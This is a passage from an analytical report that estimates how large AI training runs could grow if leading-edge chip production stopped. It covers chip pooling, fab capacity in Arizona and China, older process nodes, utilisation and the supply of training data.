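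*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines several of these techniques. As a rule of thumb, each can cut the compute needed for either training or inference about tenfold if the developer increases compute for the other by somewhat more than tenfold.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this trade-off to argue that developers should use about as much compute for training as for inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute cut the inference compute it needed to a tenth, it could use 10 units for each and serve its users equally well with 20 units instead of 101.

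The general rule covers uneven trade-offs. Let multiplying training compute by 10^β allow the developer to divide inference compute by 10^α.

1. The developer starts with T units of training and I units of inference.
2. Moving a distance t along the trade-off keeps quality the same and changes the total to T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt).
3. At the cheapest split, a tiny move in either direction saves nothing, so the extra training must cost exactly what it saves in inference. This requires βT = αI.

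The cheapest split therefore gives training this share of the total:

**training share = α / (α + β)**

Training a smaller model on more text can cut inference compute about 5-fold (α = 0.7), but it takes about 16 times as much training compute (β = 1.2). If that rate held throughout, training should get 37% of total compute. For repeated sampling on tasks whose answers are easy to check, the estimates are α = 6 and β = 3, so training should get 67%. Neither split is close to a tenfold difference between training and inference.

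Actual spending fits this rule only if experiments count as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent less than a third as much on final training runs as on inference. This could mean that developers should already be making their final runs larger. It could also mean that experiments belong on the training side, because developers need them to learn how to train well. Epoch AI also warns that the trade-offs may reach a limit and that developers cannot predict demand perfectly.

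The rule minimises the cost of serving users at a given quality, which is not the aim of a developer that wants the most capable model possible. The developer in the example could use its tripled training compute to train a model that is as good as the old one but needs less compute to run. With an even trade-off, that model would need a third of the inference compute, so half of the old serving capacity would be more than enough, but users would get no better answers.

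If the developer instead spends the tripled compute on the strongest model it can train, then under the usual scaling rule the model would be about 1.7 times as large, and each token would take about 1.7 times as much compute to produce. Half of the old serving capacity could then produce only about 29% as much text as before. The developer could recover part of the loss by distilling the large model into a smaller one.

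*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds inference compute to the scaling formula from Hoffmann's team, so that developers can choose the combination of model size and training text that needs the least total compute for the demand they expect. After a cutoff, chips would be scarce, so reducing the compute needed for each answer would be more valuable. Commercial developers might therefore use much of any extra training compute to make models smaller, and gain less capability than the size of the run suggests.

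### Can inference chips train?

Most of the installed stock could be moved to training, because developers largely use the same types of accelerator for training and for serving users. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and gives each type the work that suits it best.

Serving and training make different demands on a chip. When serving users, a model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. A chip serving many users at once can share each read among them, but memory bandwidth often still limits the speed. Pretraining processes millions of tokens together, so it depends more on arithmetic speed and on the network between servers. A few companies, such as Groq, make chips only for inference, which would be of little use in pretraining. Epoch AI's count of the installed stock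 leaves out smaller designers, so excluding their chips would hardly change the total.

The network is a more common obstacle. An operator can serve a model from many separate groups of chips that don't communicate with one another, so it has less reason to pay for fast connections between the groups. A site without those connections could join a pretraining run only by using a low-communication method such as DiLoCo, or after upgrading its network equipment.

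Reinforcement learning avoids most of this problem, because generating the model's attempts at a task is inference. The Kempner Institute's *ML Efficiency*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, says that most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating these attempts. Chips that serve users could do this work with few changes. However, generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so each chip moved to it adds fewer FLOP to the training total than it would in pretraining.

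Operators need enough inference chips for the busiest time of day, so some of them could be used for training at night. If inference had half of the fleet's chips and average demand were two-thirds of the peak, a sixth of the fleet's time would be available for training without turning users away. That would raise the example run's share of the fleet from 20% to 37%. But developers may already be using much of this time. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios.

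### Combining chips from several owners

Renting is the simplest way to combine chips, and companies already do it on a large scale. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A developer can therefore gain many chips within months if their owner would rather rent them out than use them.

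The terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX would be a problem after a cutoff. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX could give notice at the start of a 100-day training run and take the chips back before the run finished. It would have a use for them, because it trains its own models and kept enough of Colossus 2 to train the next one, Grok 5.

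Anthropic's main suppliers are also its competitors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of computing purchases and leases, but only about $70 billion of that falls due by September 2027. Much of the rest presumably depends on chips that nobody has made yet, which suppliers could not deliver after a cutoff.

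Cost alone would not prevent a much larger rental. Renting ten million H100-equivalents for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost $48 billion, less than a tenth of the capital spending that the five large owners planned for 2026. But a bid for so many chips would drive up the price, and many are already under contract to other customers.

A merger would give one company lasting control of two fleets. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had combined their fleets at the end of 2025, they would have had 1.9 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. All five leading developers together had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. These are one-time gains, and competition authorities could block such mergers or delay them for a year or more. SpaceX's merger with xAI did not combine two large fleets of AI chips, so it provides little evidence of how well combining them would work.

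In a joint project, companies would stay independent but train one model together. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter language model this way in 2021, but on a single Nvidia supercomputer. Today's rivals would have to agree on who owns the model, who may see the training methods and who covers the lost inference revenue. They would also have to make different chips work together. Anthropic needed "years of significant investment" to build software that distributes its work among several types of chip, and that software does not have to combine them all in one training run.

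A government could order companies to take part. The Defense Production Act, an American law from 1950, has allowed presidents to make companies put government contracts first, and the Trump administration used it in 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators. No government is known to have used such powers to pool AI chips, and courts have not decided whether the act would allow it. CNAS's proposals for the 2026 shortage are much milder, and include tighter export controls and more money for a public research programme, whose budget for the year was $30 million.

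A US government order could gather more chips than any company could rent, since nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. But those chips would no longer serve the hospitals, banks, software companies and government agencies that use AI models every day. The government would probably do this only for a project it considered urgent, and even then it might leave a large part of the stock in ordinary use.

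## How much computing power could the remaining chip factories add?

If a cutoff stopped only Taiwan's factories, TSMC's first Arizona factory could in principle add about 14 million H100-equivalents a year, a third of the stock in September 2026. But it would need packaging plants that will not open in the United States until 2028. If all leading-edge production stopped, 7-nanometre-class factories might add 6 to 11 million a year, and the same number of 28-nanometre wafers would add less than 2 million. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to September 2026, and none of these factories could sustain that growth.

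### If only Taiwan's factories stopped

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Its yields, meaning the share of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC originally planned for the fab to process about 20,000 wafers a month, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Commits to $40 Billion Investment of Arizona Fab* reports. That would be enough for a very large number of accelerators:

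1. A wafer has room for about 64 Blackwell dies of 800 square millimetres each.
2. If three-quarters of the dies work, one wafer supplies 48 dies, or 24 GPUs with two dies each.
3. At 240,000 wafers a year, the fab could supply 5.8 million GPUs.
4. Each GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the total is about 14 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so this one fab could nearly match Nvidia's output if it made only AI chips. But it currently makes many other chips, including more than 100 million for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a wafer holds 600 usable phone and watch chips, Apple's order takes up about 70% of the planned capacity.

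Other leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan are running or under construction:

| Fab | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm and older | Running |
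| Intel, Arizona | 2 nm class | Running |

The dates for the second Arizona fab and the Japanese one come from TSMC's earnings call in October 2026, as reported in 张's *台积电法说会*. On the same call, TSMC said it would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad, so most of its capacity will stay on the island. The fabs abroad might also struggle without Taiwan, where TSMC does its research and many of its most experienced engineers work.

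Samsung and Intel could replace only a small part of the loss. Samsung's foundry revenue, including revenue from older processes, is about a twelfth of TSMC's. Intel's newest fabs mostly make its own processors. Designs for TSMC's processes do not work in either company's fabs, so Nvidia and Google would have to redesign their chips first. But Samsung makes advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packages itself, which would be an advantage after the loss of Taiwan.

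### Packaging and memory

The Arizona fab cannot package its dies into finished accelerators. Some of its first dies for Nvidia's GB300, made in the summer of 2026, were flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026). The American packaging company Amkor plans to start production at a new Arizona plant in early 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *Amkor breaks ground on Arizona advanced packaging campus*). TSMC plans to open its own packaging plant in Arizona by 2029 (Reuters, *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*, 2026).

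To package 5.8 million GPUs a year, these plants would need to process about 32,000 CoWoS wafers a month, since roughly 15 Blackwell-sized packages fit on one wafer. That is about twice what TSMC could process in late 2023, and a quarter of the 130,000 a month that AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) forecasts for TSMC by the end of 2026. TSMC has expanded very quickly since 2023, but other firms would have less experience and would compete for the same equipment. Until they built enough capacity, finished dies would pile up in Arizona, except for those that Intel, Samsung or Amkor's existing plants in Asia could package.

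Memory would be less of a problem at first, because South Korea makes most of it and fewer accelerators would need it once Taiwan's packaging plants were lost. But SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest generation, HBM4, so it might have to return to an older type. A war that also disrupted shipping from South Korea would leave Micron as the main supplier. Memory is already scarce in 2026. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB for Rubin Ultra, an upcoming flagship chip, instead of the terabyte in early reports.

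### What an older process costs

A cutoff could also stop leading-edge production everywhere, for example if chipmakers lost ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines and their spare parts. Chipmakers could then use older processes, but the same work would require larger chips or more of them, and more electricity.

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated the cost of this in their 2020 report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*. They compared processes for a fixed number of transistors, the number in one large 5-nanometre chip. The last column adds the cost of three years of electricity to the production cost.

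| Process | Price of a wafer | Production cost | Electricity per year | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $17,000 | $430 | $190 | $1,000 |
| 7 nm | $9,300 | $420 | $240 | $1,150 |
| 28 nm | $2,900 | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 |

The 7-nanometre process cost hardly more than the 5-nanometre one, which was new and expensive in 2020. At 28 nanometres the total cost was more than seven times as high, nearly all of it for electricity. The figures are out of date and leave out high-bandwidth memory, but they still indicate that using chips one generation older is affordable, while electricity becomes the main expense with chips several generations older.

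The gap in density has grown since then, because leading-edge processes have improved. TSMC's 3-nanometre process, used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's largest foundry, fits 113 million.

Yield makes it difficult to compensate with larger dies. If defects are spread evenly at random,

**yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)**

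Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

### China's experience

China is an example of what a country can produce without leading-edge fabs, because export controls have kept out ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators on 7-nanometre-class processes. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while its predecessor, the 910C, used two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. The 950 is about half as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers.

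Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents, and about 2% of the world's installed stock. If 3% of the stock failed each year, Huawei could not replace the losses. But its output would be a substantial addition to China's own stock, because Chinese companies owned only about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

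Memory limits this output more than logic does. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

| Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of the kind used in phones and laptops | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory, in 910Cs | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028. In an optimistic scenario where China's memory production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030. That could make China the largest source of new accelerators if leading-edge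 fabs elsewhere had stopped production. But the scenario depends on years of successful expansion, partly with imported equipment.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 Blackwells. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's rack but drew almost four times as much power, so it used 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

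Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows the same weakness at a larger scale. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images of its cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales to calculate that it runs about 113,000 Ascends, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000). The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power for Horinger's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Blackwell servers need about 0.7 kilowatts for the same computing power.

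Software problems cause further losses. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia chips, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. So large-scale training on older-node chips seems possible, but switching to them takes time.

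### Two worked examples

Suppose after a cutoff of all leading-edge production, chipmakers set aside 50,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre-class capacity for accelerators like the Ascend 950. Each wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about 35% of them work, which leaves 50 dies, enough for 25 accelerators at two dies each. If packaging ruins a fifth of those, each wafer yields 20 accelerators.

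For 28 nanometres, the best precedent is Google's first TPU, from 2015. It could do 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, about 5% of the H100's 8-bit rate, but it could only run models, not train them. A training chip also needs floating-point units and faster memory connections, so 2% of the H100's rate is a reasonable guess for one the size of the TPU. Each wafer would yield about 140 working chips.

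| | 7 nm class | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Usable accelerators per wafer | 20 | 140 |
| Speed of each, in H100-equivalents | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| H100-equivalents added per year | 6.0 million | 1.7 million |
| Share of the installed stock | 14% | 4% |

The 7-nanometre figure depends heavily on yield. TSMC has reported about a third as many defects per area on its own 7-nanometre process, and at that rate the same number of wafers would add about 11 million H100-equivalents a year. TSMC also has enough capacity to make them. The process supplied 10% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which implies roughly 150,000 wafers a month at Khan and Mann's price. But most of TSMC's 7-nanometre production lines are in Taiwan, so a war that ended leading-edge production there would probably stop them too.

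Even at the lower yield, the 7-nanometre example needs memory for 12 million accelerators a year. At 96 GB each, that is about two-thirds of the memory in Nvidia's expected output for 2026. China could not supply that much any time soon. South Korea and the United States could if their memory plants were still running, because leading-edge accelerators would no longer be taking up the supply. But the plants might not be running, since Samsung and SK Hynix also use extreme-ultraviolet machines for their newer memory.

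Power would be a greater obstacle. At Horinger's ratio, 6 million H100-equivalents would need almost 13 gigawatts. The 28-nanometre chips would need about 12 gigawatts for less than a third of the computing power. This assumes that each chip draws 75 watts, the most that Google's drew, and that the rest of the server draws nearly as much again. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the whole stock counted in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts. Sites built for chips that never arrived could supply some of this power, but using it for 28-nanometre chips would be wasteful. Matching Colossus 2 would take 55 million 28-nanometre chips, which would make the networking problems of large training runs far worse.

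### How soon production could start

Restarting production of an old design would be fastest. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on a 7-nanometre process, so new A100s would need no redesign, though memory makers would have to resume making an older type of memory. Deliveries might begin within a year, but an A100 is only about a third as fast as an H100. Adapting a newer design to an older process would typically take one or two years before production could start.

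New production lines would take longer still. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year after a fab's machines are in place, according to TrendForce (2025). More advanced chips may take longer, because they go through more than 1,000 manufacturing steps.

AI companies would also have to compete for the wafers. Phone chips brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and car chips 4%. After a cutoff, phone and computer makers would try to move their chips to 7-nanometre lines, and AI servers would need some of the same capacity for processors and network switches. AI companies could probably outbid phone makers, since an accelerator sells for far more than phone chips made from the same area of silicon.

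Governments might not let AI developers outbid carmakers and weapons manufacturers, which depend heavily on 28-nanometre and older chips. In 2021, shortages of cheap chips prevented carmakers from building millions of vehicles. TSMC's fab under construction in Dresden, which will use 12- to 28-nanometre processes, is partly owned by Bosch, Infineon and NXP, all major suppliers to carmakers. Diverting its wafers to AI chips would badly damage European manufacturing and add very little AI computing power.

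### Growth or replacement

The table shows how large a stock of 42 million H100-equivalents would be five years after a cutoff if the same number of new chips arrived each year, starting in the third year, and either 3% or 9% of the stock failed annually.

| Source of new chips | Added per year | Stock with 3% failures | Stock with 9% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 million | 26 million |
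| 28 nm, 50,000 wafers a month | 1.7 million | 41 million | 31 million |
| 7 nm class, SMIC-like yield | 6 million | 54 million | 43 million |
| 7 nm class, TSMC-like yield | 11 million | 69 million | 57 million |
| First Arizona fab, accelerators only | 14 million | 78 million | 66 million |

Over those five years, production at 28 nanometres would not replace all the chips that fail. The 7-nanometre lines would replace them and might expand the stock, but to at most 1.65 times its original size, even at the higher yield. Training compute growing 5× a year increases by that factor in less than four months.

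Chip production could recover more if the cutoff were limited to Taiwan. In 2022, TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs to make a combined 600,000 wafers a year. If both made only Blackwells and packaging capacity caught up, they could supply about 36 million H100-equivalents a year, matching the whole industry's annualized sales rate in the third quarter of 2026. The stock of computing power would then grow substantially again, but by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed multiple, unless TSMC kept building fabs.

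## How much larger could the largest training run become in all?

Without any new chips, one AI developer could make its largest training run roughly 5 times as large as the biggest runs of late 2026. The leading American developers together could reach about 12 times the size of those 2026 runs, and a project with most of the world's accelerators could reach about 23 times. At the old pace, increases of this size would have taken one to two years.

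### Three possible runs

Chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 30% utilisation, these could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, which is 100 times the estimate for Grok 4's training run. The 42 million sold by September 2026 could perform 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time, or about 220 times the Grok 4 estimate.

A recent figure supports the projection of 42 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If Google still supplied 22% of new computing power, as it did at the end of 2025, the industry sold about 9 million that quarter, as projected. TPU shipments were half as large a quarter earlier, so the match may be partly luck.

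No project would get all of these chips or use them all efficiently. The cases below assume that deliveries stopped at the end of September 2026 and that owners installed every chip sold by then.

In the smallest case, OpenAI trains alone. Its fleet would reach about 7 million H100-equivalents if it quadrupled in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. Outside forecasts put the company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks would be consistent with another quadrupling. OpenAI puts 60% of its chips into the run and uses its best-connected sites, so utilisation stays at 30%.

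A national pool combines the fleets of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, the pool would hold about 20 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets quadrupled and the other three grew 2.6-fold, in line with the world's stock. The training run again gets 60% of the pool. Utilisation falls to 25% because the sites are far apart and contain a mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

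A worldwide pool would include 30 million of the 42 million chips. Utilisation would fall to 20% because the chips are spread across many companies' data centres and some are old or badly connected.

Each run lasts 200 days, about twice as long as usual. If algorithms improve 3× a year, this gives about 90% of the effective compute of a 10.9-month run, the length that gives the most, and occupies the chips for much less time.

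| | One developer | National pool | World pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents in the run | 4.2 million | 12 million | 30 million |
| Peak speed of each (FLOP per second) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Length | 200 days | 200 days | 200 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 5.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Multiple of Grok 4 | 44 | 104 | 207 |
| Multiple of the largest runs of late 2026 | 4.8 | 12 | 23 |
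| Years of growth at 5× a year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The last two rows compare the runs with 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the trend's figure for late 2026, because the largest runs have probably grown since Grok 4. Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute at 4× to 6× a year, so the world pool's headroom equals 1.8 to 2.3 years of growth.

The reductions in utilisation are guesses, because nobody has trained on this many chips. They also have to account for the loss in quality when distant sites exchange data less often. At 30% utilisation, a training run on the world pool would reach 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

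Bandwidth should not lower these figures much further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cautious limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is for a three-month run and rises to about 10²⁹ FLOP for a 200-day run.

A Chinese national pool would be far smaller. If China had a tenth of the world's stock, put 60% of it into the run and achieved 20% utilisation, the run would reach about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than half of what OpenAI could do alone. Smuggling makes China's stock hard to measure. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

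### The assumptions that matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the American national pool, whose headroom is 12 in the main calculation.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternatives | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run so far (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ or 10²⁷ | 5 or 52 |
| Share of the fleets in the run | 60% | 30% or 100% | 6 or 19 |
| Length | 200 days | 100 or 332 days | 6 or 19 |
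| Number format | 16 bits | 8 bits | 23 |
| Combined fleets (H100-equivalents) | 20 million | 13 or 30 million | 8 or 17 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 15% or 35% | 7 or 16 |

The size of today's largest run matters most, and outsiders know little about it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, Epoch AI could only say that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because its main evidence was a remark that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The table's alternatives are a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, and one of 10²⁸, about what Colossus 2 could do in six months with 8-bit numbers. This uncertainty affects only the headroom, since the pool would reach 5.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in any case.

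The number of owners who take part matters about as much, since the world pool has almost five times the headroom of a single developer. Engineering matters less. Better networks and software might raise utilisation from 25% to 35%, which would help about as much as adding two more developers the size of Google DeepMind.

If every assumption were favourable, all 42 million H100-equivalents would train one model for 332 days in 8-bit numbers at 30% utilisation. They would perform about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is a fair estimate of the physical maximum. That is 160 times as much as the largest runs of late 2026, an increase equal to a little over three years of growth.

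Each year of delay before a cutoff would roughly halve the headroom if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year and the largest runs grew fivefold. Leading developers are also taking a larger share of the stock. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grows a third faster than the total. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five, which would leave little more to pool.

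### Would there be enough data?

Larger runs also need more text. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the national pool would train a model with 21 trillion parameters on about 420 trillion tokens. Sparse models use fewer parameters for each token, so the same compute can process more text. Epoch AI's design for 23 sites used 2,000 trillion tokens. The last column below scales that figure with the square root of compute.

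| Run | Tokens for a model without experts | Tokens for a sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 270 trillion | 1,300 trillion |
| National pool | 420 trillion | 2,100 trillion |
| World pool | 590 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

All of these are far above the 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable data. After allowing for quality, access and repeated use of data, Epoch AI expected developers to have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The low end would almost be enough for the national pool to train a dense model, while the sparse models would need an amount nearer the middle of the range. A lack of data therefore probably wouldn't prevent these runs, though it might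 make them less efficient.

A developer who ran short of text could train a larger model on less of it. With only 400 trillion tokens, the world pool could use its compute to train a model with 43 trillion parameters, instead of the 29 trillion it would have under the usual rule. Training would be somewhat less efficient, and the finished model would cost more to run.

Synthetic data would help if a model trained on it learned something that it would not learn from the original data. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use, while training on it takes about 6. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token could therefore write 1,000 trillion tokens with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 4% of the national pool's run. The share of chip time would be larger, because chips that generate text leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Epoch AI thought synthetic data could increase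 the supply substantially, but called this speculation.

Reinforcement learning needs less human text, because a model can make thousands of attempts at a single mathematics or programming problem. The limit is then the supply of suitable tasks, which are scarcer in fields where software can't check the answers. Developers who spent half of a very large run's compute on reinforcement learning would need roughly 30% less pretraining text, since the text needed grows with the square root of pretraining compute.

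### The likely order of events

A cutoff would have little effect on training at first. Chips already sold would keep coming into service for three to six months, raising the working stock from 26–33 million H100-equivalents to 42 million. If packaging plants kept running, the 16 weeks' worth of dies already on their way would add about 11 million more, based on the sales rate in the third quarter of 2026.

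Developers would start moving chips between uses within weeks, once they believed the cutoff would last. A developer that acted quickly could start a training run on most of its chips within a few months and finish it about a year after the cutoff.

Pooling would take longer because the owners would have to link their sites and agree on terms, and reaching agreement could take longer than the engineering. The finishing times below are rough guesses that include the 200 days of training.

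| Run | Earliest likely finish after the cutoff | Multiple of the largest runs of late 2026 | Multiple if the old trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1 year | 4.8 | 5 |
| National pool | 2 years | 12 | 25 |
| World pool | 3 years | 23 | 125 |

The largest run could therefore stay on its old trend for about a year. After that, organising a larger pool of chips would take longer than the old trend would have taken to produce the same increase in size, so even a successful world pool would finish about a year behind the trend.

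After that, the largest run could grow only if owners trained for even longer or got more chips from the remaining factories. Failures would slowly reduce the stock, and developers would have to train on chips old enough that they would replace them today. According to Epoch AI, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. The H100 reached that age in 2026, but the world pool would still depend on it in 2029.

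### Earlier estimates

The most detailed earlier calculation, published by Epoch AI in 2024, assumed no cutoff and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit. It estimated that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. After a cutoff in 2026, a run that pooled most of the world's chips would reach half the size that Epoch AI expected to be feasible for a single company by 2030.

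Epoch AI's figures imply about 2.6 times as much training per H100-equivalent as the world pool gets, partly because it assumed developers would use 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI also expected the best-supplied company to have a third of AI data-centre capacity and to put 80% of that into one run. This would be 26% of the total, compared with 10% for OpenAI in the calculation above.

A cutoff of leading-edge chips would set AI back by less time than the cutoff lasted. Discussions of how a war over Taiwan would affect AI often start from the time needed to rebuild the island's chip industry, which could be ten years or more. In the simple model in which training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, a ten-year cutoff with a headroom of 12 would leave capabilities about five years behind the old trend. Existing chips would let compute keep growing at its usual rate for the first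 year and a half, and better algorithms would supply 41% of normal progress after that. If the chip shortage also slowed algorithmic progress, the delay would be longer.

This arithmetic leaves out other effects of a war. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Daniel Carey traced chips through the economy to model the loss of Taiwan's supply, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States. Shortages elsewhere in the economy would give governments, particularly China's, strong reasons to use their remaining chips for something other than a record training run.

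### Why the maximum is unlikely to be reached

Even before a cutoff, developers did not use all their computing power for their largest training runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, in December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time GPT-4 took. That is roughly 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times the estimate for Grok 4. No developer is publicly known to have trained a model that large in the year since, although one may have done so without announcing it.

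A larger training run may not produce a much better model. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's compute. Some observers suspect that xAI's algorithms were worse than its rivals'. A developer with a fixed number of chips might first use them to find better algorithms.

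Pooling would also be expensive for what it adds. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, the chips for the single developer's run would cost about $40 billion and those for the world pool almost $290 billion. The world pool's run would be 4.8 times as large. Ho and colleagues' estimate for a tenfold increase in compute implies that this would improve the model by about as much as six months of recent progress. The same chips could instead train almost five models of the size one developer could manage alone, which rival companies would probably prefer.

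Rents would rise well above $2 after a cutoff, because customers would want the same chips. Epoch AI expects demand for AI agents to cause a shortage of computing power even as chip deliveries grow, raising the price of the best models and moving everyday users to smaller ones. More efficient models could free some chips for training, but most of those chips would go back to serving customers as long as customers paid more for answers than developers expected to gain from a larger model.

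A commercial developer would therefore probably stop near the single-developer case, with a run about 5 times as large as those of late 2026. A run 12 times as large, using the national pool, would probably require a government that wanted one very capable model enough to override the owners' interests. Using the world pool would require several governments to agree on who controlled the model while each was short of chips.

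## How fast would AI still improve with a fixed amount of compute?

If algorithms kept getting 3× more efficient each year, AI would keep improving at about 41% of its old pace after the largest training run stopped growing. But the 3× figure is uncertain, and it comes from years when compute was growing fast. Without that growth, algorithms might improve more slowly, though AI systems that do research might speed up their improvement.

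### Three slopes

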